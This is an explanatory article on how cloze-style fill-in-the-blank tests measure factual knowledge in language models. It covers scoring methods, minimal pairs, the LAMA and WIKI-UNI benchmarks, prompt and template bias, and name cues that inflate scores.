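# Fill-in-the-blank tests of language model knowledge: templates, minimal pairs and misleading answer options

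## How fill-in-the-blank tests of knowledge are built and scored

A fill-in-the-blank test of a language model consists of sentences that are each missing a word or phrase, and a rule for deciding whether the model fills the gap correctly. For a typical item, "Dante was born in ___", the tester counts the fact as known if the model assigns "Florence" a higher probability than the alternatives. Psychologists call such a sentence a cloze item. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the format to a 1953 paper by Taylor. When people take the test, they write down the word they expect, and the share who choose a given word is that word's cloze probability.

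In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used the format to measure how many facts a model had learned from its training text, in a test they named LAMA, for Language Model Analysis. Researchers call a set of test sentences like this a probe (elsewhere the word can mean a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which is a different method). The approach spread quickly, and Shaier, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *MALAMUTE*, put the number of cloze datasets at more than 80. It appeals to researchers partly because models already predict words and so need no extra training. However, a model can predict the right word for reasons that have little to do with the fact.

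### Tokens, probabilities and two kinds of model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models therefore assign probabilities to strings of tokens, and only indirectly to strings of characters (*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, 2025). Different models can split the same word differently. One version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, keeps "togo" whole, while the version that distinguishes capital letters splits "Togo" into "To" and "go".

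A causal model, such as a GPT model, predicts each token from the text before it. Given "Dante was born in", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A masked model, such as BERT, fills a gap using the text on both sides. The tester replaces a token with a special mask token, and the model outputs a probability for every token that could stand there. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", only the masked model can use the year to fill the gap, because a causal model predicting the missing token has read only the text before it.

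Testers usually work with logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a longer text is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn that product into a sum. All the figures here use natural logarithms, so 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one chance in two and −6.9 means one in a thousand.

### Building a small test

To test whether a model has learned the capitals of countries, a tester starts with a relation, "has capital", and a list of facts that express it. Databases such as Wikidata store these facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Uganda, has capital, Kampala). The tester then writes a template, a sentence with slots, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]". Each word inserted in a slot is a filler. Putting "Uganda", "France" or "Bhutan" in the X slot and leaving the Y slot blank gives one cloze item per country.

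For the largest part of LAMA, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each of 41 Wikidata relations and drew up to 1,000 facts per relation. This takes little work, but an awkward template spoils every item made from it. Shaier and colleagues argue that templates bias a model's predictions, so they took their 116,887 items from the sentences and paragraphs of 71 university textbooks instead. This gives them less control, because two textbook sentences differ in many ways at once.

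The answer options are the candidate fillers for the blank. One counts as correct and the others are distractors. In LAMA, the distractors were all the other words in a vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens shared by every tested model. A tester can also offer a short list, such as Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan. The choice of options affects how strongly a right answer indicates knowledge. A blind guess almost never succeeds against the full vocabulary, but a model can rule out most of the distractors if it has learned only that the blank takes the name of a city. When the options are four capitals, knowing the type of answer no longer helps, but a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

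A simple way to score the test is to count an item as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability, then report the share of correct items.

### From one-token answers to whole phrases

LAMA included only single-token answers. A masked model fills each mask with one token, so an answer such as "Buenos Aires" needs several masks, and the tester has to decide how many to provide, in what order the model fills them and how to combine the results. The number of masks also gives the model a hint about the answer. Petroni and colleagues excluded longer answers, arguing that these extra choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

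Requiring answers to be a single token excludes many of them. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) checked the names of 194 member countries of the United Nations and found that the rule discards 32% of them for the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, 27% for the version that does not, and 88% for RoBERTa, a later masked model. A comparison of several models can use only the words that are single tokens in all of them. The rule also removes well-known answers. *X-FACTR* (2020) points out that "United States" takes more than one token, and *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) notes that in the multilingual version of BERT "Hamburg" is one token while the French "Hambourg" is two. *Multilingual LAMA* provides several masks for such names and averages the log-probabilities of the pieces. One-token answers are still used where a clean comparison of two words matters more than coverage, as in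 all 648 prompt pairs in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026).

With a causal model the usual solution is to insert each option in turn and see how probable the model finds the result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the recipe that their widely used testing software follows. The tester appends an option to the question and runs the model once over the combined text. At every position the model outputs probabilities for the next token, so the tester can look up the value for each token of the option and add the logarithms:

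log P(option | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The tester repeats this for each option, and the one with the highest sum is the model's answer.

Wiland and colleagues score the complete sentence, so the blank can stand anywhere in it. Because the options share the same template, this gives the same ranking as comparing each option's probability given the template. In their illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" has a log-probability of −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The difference of 0.9 between the top two makes Kampala about 2.5 times as probable as Bandar Seri Begawan. Each additional token lowers the total log-probability, so this method tends to favour short options, and testers have devised several corrections for length.

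Masked models have no direct equivalent, because they do not build a sentence from left to right. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is calculated by making one copy of the sentence per token, masking a different token in each copy, and adding up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer has split. If "souvenir" is split into "so", "uven" and "ir", and only "so" is masked, the remaining pieces make it very easy to predict. Their correction, which Wiland and colleagues adopted, also masks the later pieces of the same word. The method needs one run of the model per token, but it remains in use, for example in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025).

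All of this requires the model's probabilities, which many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university mathematics, makes the usual compromise by using summed log-probabilities to score models with public weights and generated text to score the rest. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, log-probability scoring is now more common in evaluating pretraining, while the standard for models that have gone through later training is to check the answer they write out.

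### Minimal pairs

Researchers build minimal pairs to find out which part of a sentence the model used, because a high score doesn't show this. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one controlled respect, so researchers can trace a different response to that difference.

The method comes from the study of grammar. A model that has learned English agreement should assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why the two sentences must convey the same message. The probability of a sentence depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store" are both grammatical, but the first is more probable because few people are called Cordelia. The effect of the message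 can outweigh that of grammar. GPT-2, an early causal model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", which is consistent with how rarely people mention more than one moon.

A test of knowledge should vary the meaning of the sentences while keeping their grammar, length and word frequency constant. The contrast can go in three places.

Some tests keep the sentence fixed and offer answer options that differ in the property being tested. *PROST* (2021), a test about physical objects, uses five objects that break and five that do not. This design has a weakness, because two nouns never differ only in that property. One is always more common than the other or fits the sentence more naturally.

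The contrast can also lie in the sentence frame. The options stay the same and a small change in the frame reverses which of them is true. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took an example from a psychological experiment: "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", with "bird" and "tree" as the options. BERT preferred the true option in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. Anyone who had run only the affirmative half would have reported a perfect score. (People are not immune either. In the original experiment an electrical brain response to the last word, about 400 milliseconds after it appeared, also favoured "bird" in both sentences.)

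The contrast can also lie in the preceding context. A tester might put "The floor was concrete" or "The floor was thick foam" before "The glass fell and broke", then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the second sentence. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) pairs contexts in this way. Because the scored sentence is identical in both cases, its length and word frequencies cannot explain a difference.

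Changing one word in a question can change its meaning in more than one way. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, made 126,756 pairs of questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", then discarded 17% of them. Most of the rejected questions failed because the negation did not apply cleanly to the whole original statement. Of these failures, 84% involved "never", which adds a reference to time that the original did not have.

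### A worked example: the glass and the pillow

The following example is invented, numbers included. A tester gives a masked model two frames and two options, glass and pillow.

| Sentence frame | Probability of "glass" | Probability of "pillow" | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The [blank] broke when it fell | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 | 3.69 |
| The [blank] did not break when it fell | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 25 | 3.22 |

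The model picks "glass" both times. If the test used only the affirmative frame, the tester would conclude that the model has learned which of the two objects is fragile. With both frames, the model gets one item right out of two. A model that answered "glass" to every sentence would get the same score, so the one right answer is weak evidence that the model has learned which object is fragile.

The log-ratios give more information than the picks. In the affirmative frame, "glass" is 40 times as probable as "pillow", which gives a log-ratio of 3.69 (the natural logarithm of 40). In the negated frame it is 25 times as probable, which gives 3.22. The words "did not" therefore lowered the log-ratio by 0.47, which is the right direction, and cut the lead of "glass" by a factor of 1.6, but the lead was far too large for this to change the pick.

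Most of the lead comes from the answer prior, which is how probable the model finds an option before it sees the information that decides the question. If the two frames shift the log-ratio by equal amounts in opposite directions, each shifts it by about 0.23, and the prior preference for "glass" is the average of the two log-ratios, 3.45, or about fifteen times as large. The shifts may well be unequal, but the difference of 0.47 between the log-ratios does not depend on their being equal, because any preference that is the same in both frames cancels in the subtraction. Biderman and colleagues describe another way to remove the prior, which is to measure the option's log-probability without the question, after an empty text or just the word "Answer:", and subtract it from the log-probability with the question.

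A causal model has to be scored on the whole sentence, because the blank comes before the words that decide the answer. When the model predicts the token after "The", it has not yet processed the words that show whether anything broke, so "glass" and "pillow" each have the same probability in both frames. Scoring only the blank would therefore measure only the answer prior. The log-ratio for the whole sentence combines the preference for "glass" over "pillow" after "The" with the difference in how well the rest of the sentence follows from each noun. Comparing the two frames cancels the preference after "The", leaving the effect of the words that decide the answer.

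A model that had learned how people write could reasonably prefer "glass" to "pillow" in both frames, for the same reason that "He" beats "Cordelia". A pillow is more likely to survive a fall, but glasses usually break, so people remark on one that did not, and hardly anyone reports that a pillow did not break. Ettinger was aware of this problem with negation and added 16 sentences from a later experiment, including some that people would naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy". For the glass and the pillow, the shift between frames is a fairer measure than which word wins. Even the shift proves only that the model responds to the frame, because "broke" and "glass" often occur together in text, and that association alone could produce a difference of 0.47.

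Real models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered a question correctly without the negation, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). The six models with public weights repeated an answer more often when they had originally been more confident in it. This is what one would expect if negation weakens a model's preference for its original answer, but sometimes not enough to change the answer.

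### What "the model knows this" could mean

Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it can fill in the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact. This is a weak sense of "know", because the model only has to give the correct answer once, for one wording.

A stricter sense requires the preference to hold when the sentence is reworded. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. It is hard to say either that such a model knows the capital of Germany or that it has no idea.

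An even stricter standard requires that the model can use the fact, so that its other answers fit. For example, a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami might also be expected to know that he lives in Miami. Fierro and colleagues tried this kind of check on Meta's Llama 3 with the statement that platypuses are mammals. Its answers affirmed the statement and that platypuses have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know the fact under a definition that forbids contradictions, but it does under a looser one that requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions.

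Specialists disagree about what should count as knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, 54% of the philosophers said current language models do not know things and 11% said they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. An ordinary cloze test cannot settle this disagreement, because it measures knowledge only in the weak sense.

Even in the weak sense, a test can go wrong in both directions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student can fail despite having it. They argue that researchers readily suspect language models of performing well without competence, but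 tend to forget that models can also have competence and fail.

A test gives a model credit for a fact it doesn't know when something else leads the model to the right option. The answer prior can do this, as in the glass example. So can an artefact, which is a feature of how the test was made that reveals the answer.

A test can miss what a model knows for trivial reasons. LAMA's expected answer to "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" was "dog", but BERT ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, which counted as an error. For an Australian politician's party, it ranked "Labour" ahead of the expected "Labor". Test conditions can also cause misses. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can use more or fewer computing steps on the same sentence. In an item about putting glow sticks in jars, the model had to choose which of the two had been too big. With few steps it preferred "jars",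 which is wrong, and with more it preferred "glow sticks". The output format can be an obstacle too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that cannot give its answer in the required form may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. This is a reason to score by probability when the tester has the choice.

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better template might always bring out more. This argument applies only to wrong answers. If some of the right answers are lucky, a score can also overstate what the model knows, and they concede in the same paper that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts.

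## LAMA: when a few common answers fill the test

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. The largest is T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia sentences, which supplied 34,039 facts for the 41 relations with hand-written templates. Petroni and colleagues added 5,527 facts about people's births and deaths, 11,458 common-sense statements from the ConceptNet database, and 305 questions from a reading test. They rewrote the questions as statements, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

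LAMA's measure, precision at one, is the share of items the model answers correctly in each relation, averaged over the relations. Some items have several right answers, since Kenya, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries. When the expected answer is Uganda, LAMA removes the other correct countries from the candidates so that the model does not lose the point for naming one of them.

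BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, scored 32.3% on the T-REx facts, 19.2% on ConceptNet, 17.4% on the rewritten questions and 10.5% on births and deaths. A conventional program scored 33.8% on the T-REx facts after reading the sentences that stated them, with help matching names. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models might become a viable alternative to databases extracted from text.

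The results also include a simple baseline that gives the same answer to every item in a relation, the one that is most often correct. It scored 22.0% on T-REx. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the test's answers to find the most common one. Even so, it shows that the evidence for BERT-large's knowledge is spread unevenly across relations. In the two relations where each subject has its own answer, such as capitals, the baseline scored 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%. In the 16 relations where a subject can have several answers and an answer can have several subjects (a country has several neighbours, and so does each neighbour), the baseline scored 22.0% and BERT-large only 24.3%.

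The baseline does well because a few answers are correct for many of the items. "French" is the right answer to more than half of the items about native languages, and "jazz" is the right answer to more than 70% of those about musical genres.

### Searching for better templates

A hand-written template may not resemble the sentences from which a model learned a fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give the example of DirectX, a Microsoft product. BERT filled the blank in "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but filled the one in "___ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft". They argued, as Petroni and colleagues had, that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, and they tried to raise that bound by searching for better templates.

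They found new templates by collecting Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and keeping the words that connect them. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of Wikidata facts to choose the best templates and decide how much weight to give each.

For BERT-base, the smaller version, using the best single template for each relation raised the score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%. The score is 52.6% if a fact counts as known when any template produces it, but dozens of templates give a model many chances to guess right.

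Some of the gains probably reflect hidden knowledge. Changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points, and the first version's only flaw was its awkward English. Other gains are harder to interpret. The weighted combination for religion gave almost a fifth of its weight to a template built around "tirthankara", a term for a Jain spiritual teacher that hardly applies to people of other religions.

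Because the answers are skewed, Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score in which every distinct answer counts equally, however many items it has. Always giving the most common answer scores 2.2% on this measure instead of 22.0%. BERT-base improves by 3.8 points (from 22.8% to 26.6%) instead of 8.5, and the best single template no longer improves on the hand-written one. More than half of the original gain therefore came from doing better on common answers. The new templates may have steered the model towards those answers, or helped it recall facts about well-known places and languages.

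### The same relations with equally frequent answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test, WIKI-UNI, to distinguish between these possibilities. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA and also uses only one-token answers, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. They sampled up to 50,000 Wikidata triples per relation and counted how often each answer occurred. They then dropped answers with counts below the median and removed triples for the others until each matched the median, which left about 70,000 facts.

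A model that uses the subject of each sentence should spread its answers much more widely on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but BERT-large hardly did so with the hand-written templates.

| Average per relation | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered by the commonest correct answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Items covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Items on which the model gave its most frequent prediction | 31.09% | 27.12% |
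| Items on which it gave one of its five most frequent predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Precision at one | 30.36% | 16.47% |

On WIKI-UNI, any five answers together are correct for at most 7.78% of the items, yet the model gave its five most frequent answers on 52.18%. At least 44 of every 100 predictions were therefore wrong answers from these five. Cao and colleagues also compared the distribution of the model's predictions over the possible answers in the two tests. The two distributions had a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations, with both hand-written and searched templates. Results for RoBERTa-large were similar, and its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

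### Hiding the subject

If the subject has so little influence on the predictions, they must come largely from the rest of the sentence. Cao and colleagues checked this with a frame-only baseline, in which they masked the subject as well as the answer ("___ was born in ___") and recorded the model's probabilities for the second blank. With the subject hidden, these probabilities depend only on the frame. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's predictions on the full WIKI-UNI sentences.

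A template can strongly bias a model toward one answer, even without a subject. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) restricted the options for each relation to words of the right type. When they hid the subject of "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also predicted "Christian" when the subject was "Albanians", for which the answer in LAMA is "Muslim".

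Cao and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as guided guessing, in which the candidate answers come from the frame and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. The correlations fit this description, but they compare whole distributions, so they are weak evidence about individual items. A model that gave the right birthplace for a fair number of people and answered "London" for the rest would also produce a distribution resembling the frame's. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested individual LAMA items, comparing how high the right answer ranked with the subject visible and with it hidden. The correlation between the two ranks was only 0.26 for hand-written templates, and between 0.37 and 0.43 for templates that a program had optimised on training facts.

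### Do better templates find more knowledge?

Cao and colleagues suspected that searched templates score well because their frames happen to suggest the answers that are common in LAMA. To measure the fit, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

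The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that 50% of the answers in a test are Paris, 30% London and 20% Rome (invented numbers). If a frame gives Paris a probability of 0.1, London 0.3 and Rome 0.6, its divergence from those answers is 0.59. If it gives Paris only 0.0001, keeps London at 0.3 and gives Rome the rest, the divergence rises to 4.0. The divergence is therefore large when a frame almost rules out an answer that is common in the test.

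The hand-written templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.36% on LAMA. Jiang and colleagues' mined templates averaged 10.40 and scored 39.49%. Templates from AutoPrompt, a program that searches for strings of words that raise the score, averaged 10.27 and scored 40.36%. Three averages are weak evidence that lower divergence goes with higher scores, but for some individual relations the scores differ widely between templates. For place of work, "x used to work in y" had a divergence of 19.07 and scored 11.01%, while "x was born in y", which states a different fact, had a divergence of 2.21 and scored 40.25%. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.58% and "x is y citizen" scored zero.

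This is a serious problem for the lower-bound argument. A search that rewards accuracy will keep any template that raises the score, even one that no longer expresses the relation being tested. However, "was born in" may not have won only by suggesting LAMA's most common cities. Many people work where they were born, so a model that knows a person's birthplace could sometimes use it to answer correctly. The two templates also call for different kinds of words. "Used to work in" can be followed by "advertising" or "films", and if the model spreads its probability over such words, its predictions will have a high divergence from any list of cities.

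Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this second difference matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues put ten completed example sentences, none containing the right answer, before each item. For work locations, the share of predictions that were cities rose by 70.55 points and precision rose by 26.10 points, to about 37%. The original template's precision was therefore close to that of "was born in" once the examples showed that the blank called for a city. Across all relations, the examples raised precision from 30.36% to 36.23%, but they were as likely to lower the right answer's rank among words of the same type as to raise it.

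Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that the searched templates fit the test, because their answer options were all of the right type. They tested BERT-base with four sets of templates, including one from OptiPrompt, which optimises the model's numerical inputs directly instead of searching for words.

| Templates | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | LAMA, always giving the frame's favourite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
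| Hand-written | 37.1% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 38.1% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 23.1% | 16.5% |

OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates falls from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, where the answers are evenly distributed, and AutoPrompt's falls from 6.8 to 0.6. A likely reason, shown in the last column, is that the top-ranked answers for their frames are right much more often on LAMA.

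### How much of the fall is ignorance?

Cao and colleagues concluded that earlier good results on LAMA came mainly from templates that fit the distribution of its answers. The results for hand-written templates don't support so strong a conclusion. If BERT-base always gave the answer that each template favours on its own, it would score only 5.2% on LAMA, but it actually scores 37.1%. The 5.2% leaves out part of a template's effect, because the template can also decide between two or three answers that the subject leaves open, but much of the score is still unexplained.

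WIKI-UNI may also be harder. Cao and colleagues deleted the rarest answers but gave the rest equal weight, which moves the test away from Paris and London and towards places that people write about less. Petroni and colleagues had already noticed that BERT-large did better on answers that appeared more often in its training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested how well 38 later models recall scholarly references, found that recall improves with model size and with how often the topic appears in the training data. The subjects also differ. Every T-REx fact comes with a matching sentence from Wikipedia, which BERT trained on. WIKI-UNI's facts come straight from Wikidata, so BERT may have read nothing about some of the people and places in them.

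Jiang and colleagues' second score offers a rough check because it gives every answer equal weight while keeping LAMA's own facts. With hand-written templates, BERT-large falls 6.6 points under this score, from 32.3% to 25.7%, compared with a fall of 13.9 points from LAMA to WIKI-UNI. The two experiments differ in some details, but the comparison suggests that about half of the fall on WIKI-UNI comes from less familiar facts. Equal weighting also increases BERT-large's lead over always giving the most common answer from 10.3 points to 23.5. BERT-large must therefore be using the subject to some extent, though this may only mean that some subjects' names suggest the answer.

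Xu and colleagues tried to remove the frame's influence directly. Just before a model computes word probabilities, it represents the blank as a long list of numbers. They computed this list once for the full sentence and once with the subject hidden, subtracted the second from the first, and had the model choose a word from the difference. With hand-written templates, BERT-large's score fell from 38.7% to 32.2% on LAMA and rose from 22.6% to 26.1% on WIKI-UNI, so the gap between the tests shrank from 16.1 points to 6.1. For Llama 2 7B, a causal model from 2023, the gap shrank less, from 24.4 points to 16.5.

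The remaining gap is probably not an exact measure of how much harder WIKI-UNI's facts are, because the subtraction is unlikely to remove exactly the frame's influence. A sentence with two blanks is an unusual input, and the frame may affect the model differently there than in an ordinary sentence. But the rise on WIKI-UNI does show that the frame had been hiding some knowledge, so a strong frame can lower a score as well as raise it. For example, BERT-base first predicted "forward" as the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask, but after the subtraction it correctly predicted "goaltender".

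### A causal account of the problem

A year later, much of the same team proposed a more general explanation in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They drew a diagram of everything that influences a test score, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A tester wants to measure the model's effect on the score, but the diagram also contains three backdoor paths, which link the model and the score through a common cause.

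A model's score depends partly on the wording of the template. Ordinary habits of language shape both the text a model learns from and the template a tester writes, and the model scores higher if the two happen to match. On the relation for the languages people speak, BERT-large's precision ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% across several templates with the same meaning. On a relation about ownership, three of the four models tested each scored highest on at least one of four templates.

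A model's answer can also depend on which name the test uses for the subject. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". Each of the four models tested gave the same answer for all of a subject's names in fewer than 40% of cases on average.

Finally, training data affects LAMA scores, since LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia and only some models trained on it. After further training on 99,000 Wikipedia sentences that state LAMA facts, BERT-large improved from 39.08% to 42.51% and GPT-2 medium from 22.60% to 33.12%. This reduced the difference between them from 16.5 points to 9.4, so a good part of BERT's apparent superiority was due to its training data.

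To correct for these influences, the team proposed to average over templates and names:

P(score | do(model), relation) = Σ P(template, names) · P(score | model, relation, template, names)

The sum runs over all combinations of templates and names. "do(model)" means that the tester sets the model independently of everything normally correlated with it. Nobody can list every valid wording or say how common each one is, so the researchers drew a sample and treated all wordings as equally likely.

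They tested the correction by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most frequent ranking of all eight appeared in 5.5% of the runs with one randomly chosen template and set of names each time, 25.5% with LAMA's original wording, and 68.5% with averaging.

This makes comparisons between models much more stable, but the scores can still be wrong. If every template for birthplaces favours London, their average will too, and that bias will still raise scores on a test where many of the people were born there. Averaging over different names for the same LAMA facts also does not remove the advantage of a model trained on the Wikipedia text that contains those facts. The average estimates how well a model does on typical wording, while Jiang and colleagues searched for the wording that draws out the most knowledge.

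### Prompt bias in newer models

All these results except the test of Llama 2 concern models from 2018 to 2020. Less direct evidence shows that current models also have strong default answers that depend on wording. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. For 77.7% of the requests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 54.5%. These requests have no correct answer, so they resemble the frame-only baseline, in which the prompt gives no reason to prefer one option.

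Vo and colleagues then put each request into 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. On average across the four models they tested, only about a quarter of the default answers stayed the same, so most defaults depended on how the request was worded. Training after pretraining seems to add defaults. In Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, the share of requests with a default answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end. These results don't show how often a model gives a default answer in place of a fact it has learned.

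In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models, including recent ones from the Qwen3 and Ministral families, statements that contradicted facts such as the capital of a country. They then checked whether the models answered from memory or from the statement. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 80 percentage points.

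Researchers who build new tests now take precautions against these effects. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, wrote five Persian templates for each relation and averaged the scores, a method similar to the one recommended in the causal account. To measure how well a model does without the relevant knowledge, they also tested a small model with no training in Persian. It chose the right answer to Persian items 26.0% of the time when the distractors resembled the right answer, and 31.4% when they were random answers from the same relation. Blind guessing among the five options would give 20%.

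Other successors changed the answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) notes that BEAR uses a balanced set of answers for each relation. According to *REAP* (2026), a system for extracting facts from language models, a series of competitions that began in 2022 has dropped LAMA's assumption that each item has exactly one right answer, so entrants must give every right answer, or none if none exists.

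Tests can also miss what newer models know. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash simple factual questions built from templates. They chose four relations with many possible answers to make lucky guesses less likely. With reasoning switched off, the model answered 45.7% correctly on the first try. When they switched reasoning on but replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, it answered 55.4% correctly. The filler contained no information about the questions, so the model must already have learned the additional facts.

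## Names, primes and negation: word cues in LAMA sentences

Cao and colleagues hid the subject of each sentence to measure how strongly a template favours some answers on its own. Their test does not show why a visible subject changes the answer. The model may have learned a fact about the person or thing, or it may only be responding to the spelling of the name. Three altered versions of LAMA test for such word cues. One removes items whose subject's name suggests the answer, one puts a misleading word before the sentence, and one adds "not".

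### Names that suggest the answer

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) describe a quiz contestant who correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. Jean is a typical French name, so the host then asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant says Italian. The contestant has scored 50%, but the first answer now looks like a guess based on the name. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

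Guesses like these can score well on LAMA because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. Poerner and colleagues therefore used two filters to make a smaller test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names").

The string filter deletes an item if the answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of all items, but 81% of items about manufacturers and 75% of items about what something is named after.

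The person filter covers seven relations about people's languages, nationality and places of birth and death. For the item about Jean Marais, BERT completes the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French is among its top three answers for either name, the filter deletes the item. For the relations about nationality and places, "city" or "country" replaces "language". The filter removed 58% of the items about native languages.

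The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations. The starting scores are slightly lower than those in the previous section because they also include the items about births and deaths.

| Model | LAMA | After the string filter | After both filters (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base, entity vectors instead of names | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
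| BERT-base, entity vectors and names | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

Most of BERT-base's 9-point drop comes from the string filter, which removes items that a model could answer by copying a word from the sentence. The person filter lowers the average by only 2.1 points, but it affects seven of the 44 relations, so the loss in those seven averages about 13 points.

The fall does not by itself prove that BERT was using the names, because the deleted items might have been easier for another reason. For example, products that carry their maker's name may be more famous, so BERT may have read more about them. The third row of the table shows a test of this possibility. An entity vector is a list of numbers that represents one Wikipedia page, which a program called Wikipedia2Vec learns from Wikipedia's text and links. Poerner and colleagues converted these into the format of BERT's own word vectors and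 left the rest of BERT unchanged. The model then had a vector for Jean Marais but none of the letters of his name, and it answered French for all five actors.

This version's score fell by only 0.9 points. If the remaining items were about much harder facts, the score should have fallen further, so the loss of helpful names probably explains most of the fall in BERT's score. The control isn't perfect, because the entity vectors bring in knowledge from outside BERT. A fact could be easy to recover from a Wikipedia vector even if BERT had hardly learned it.

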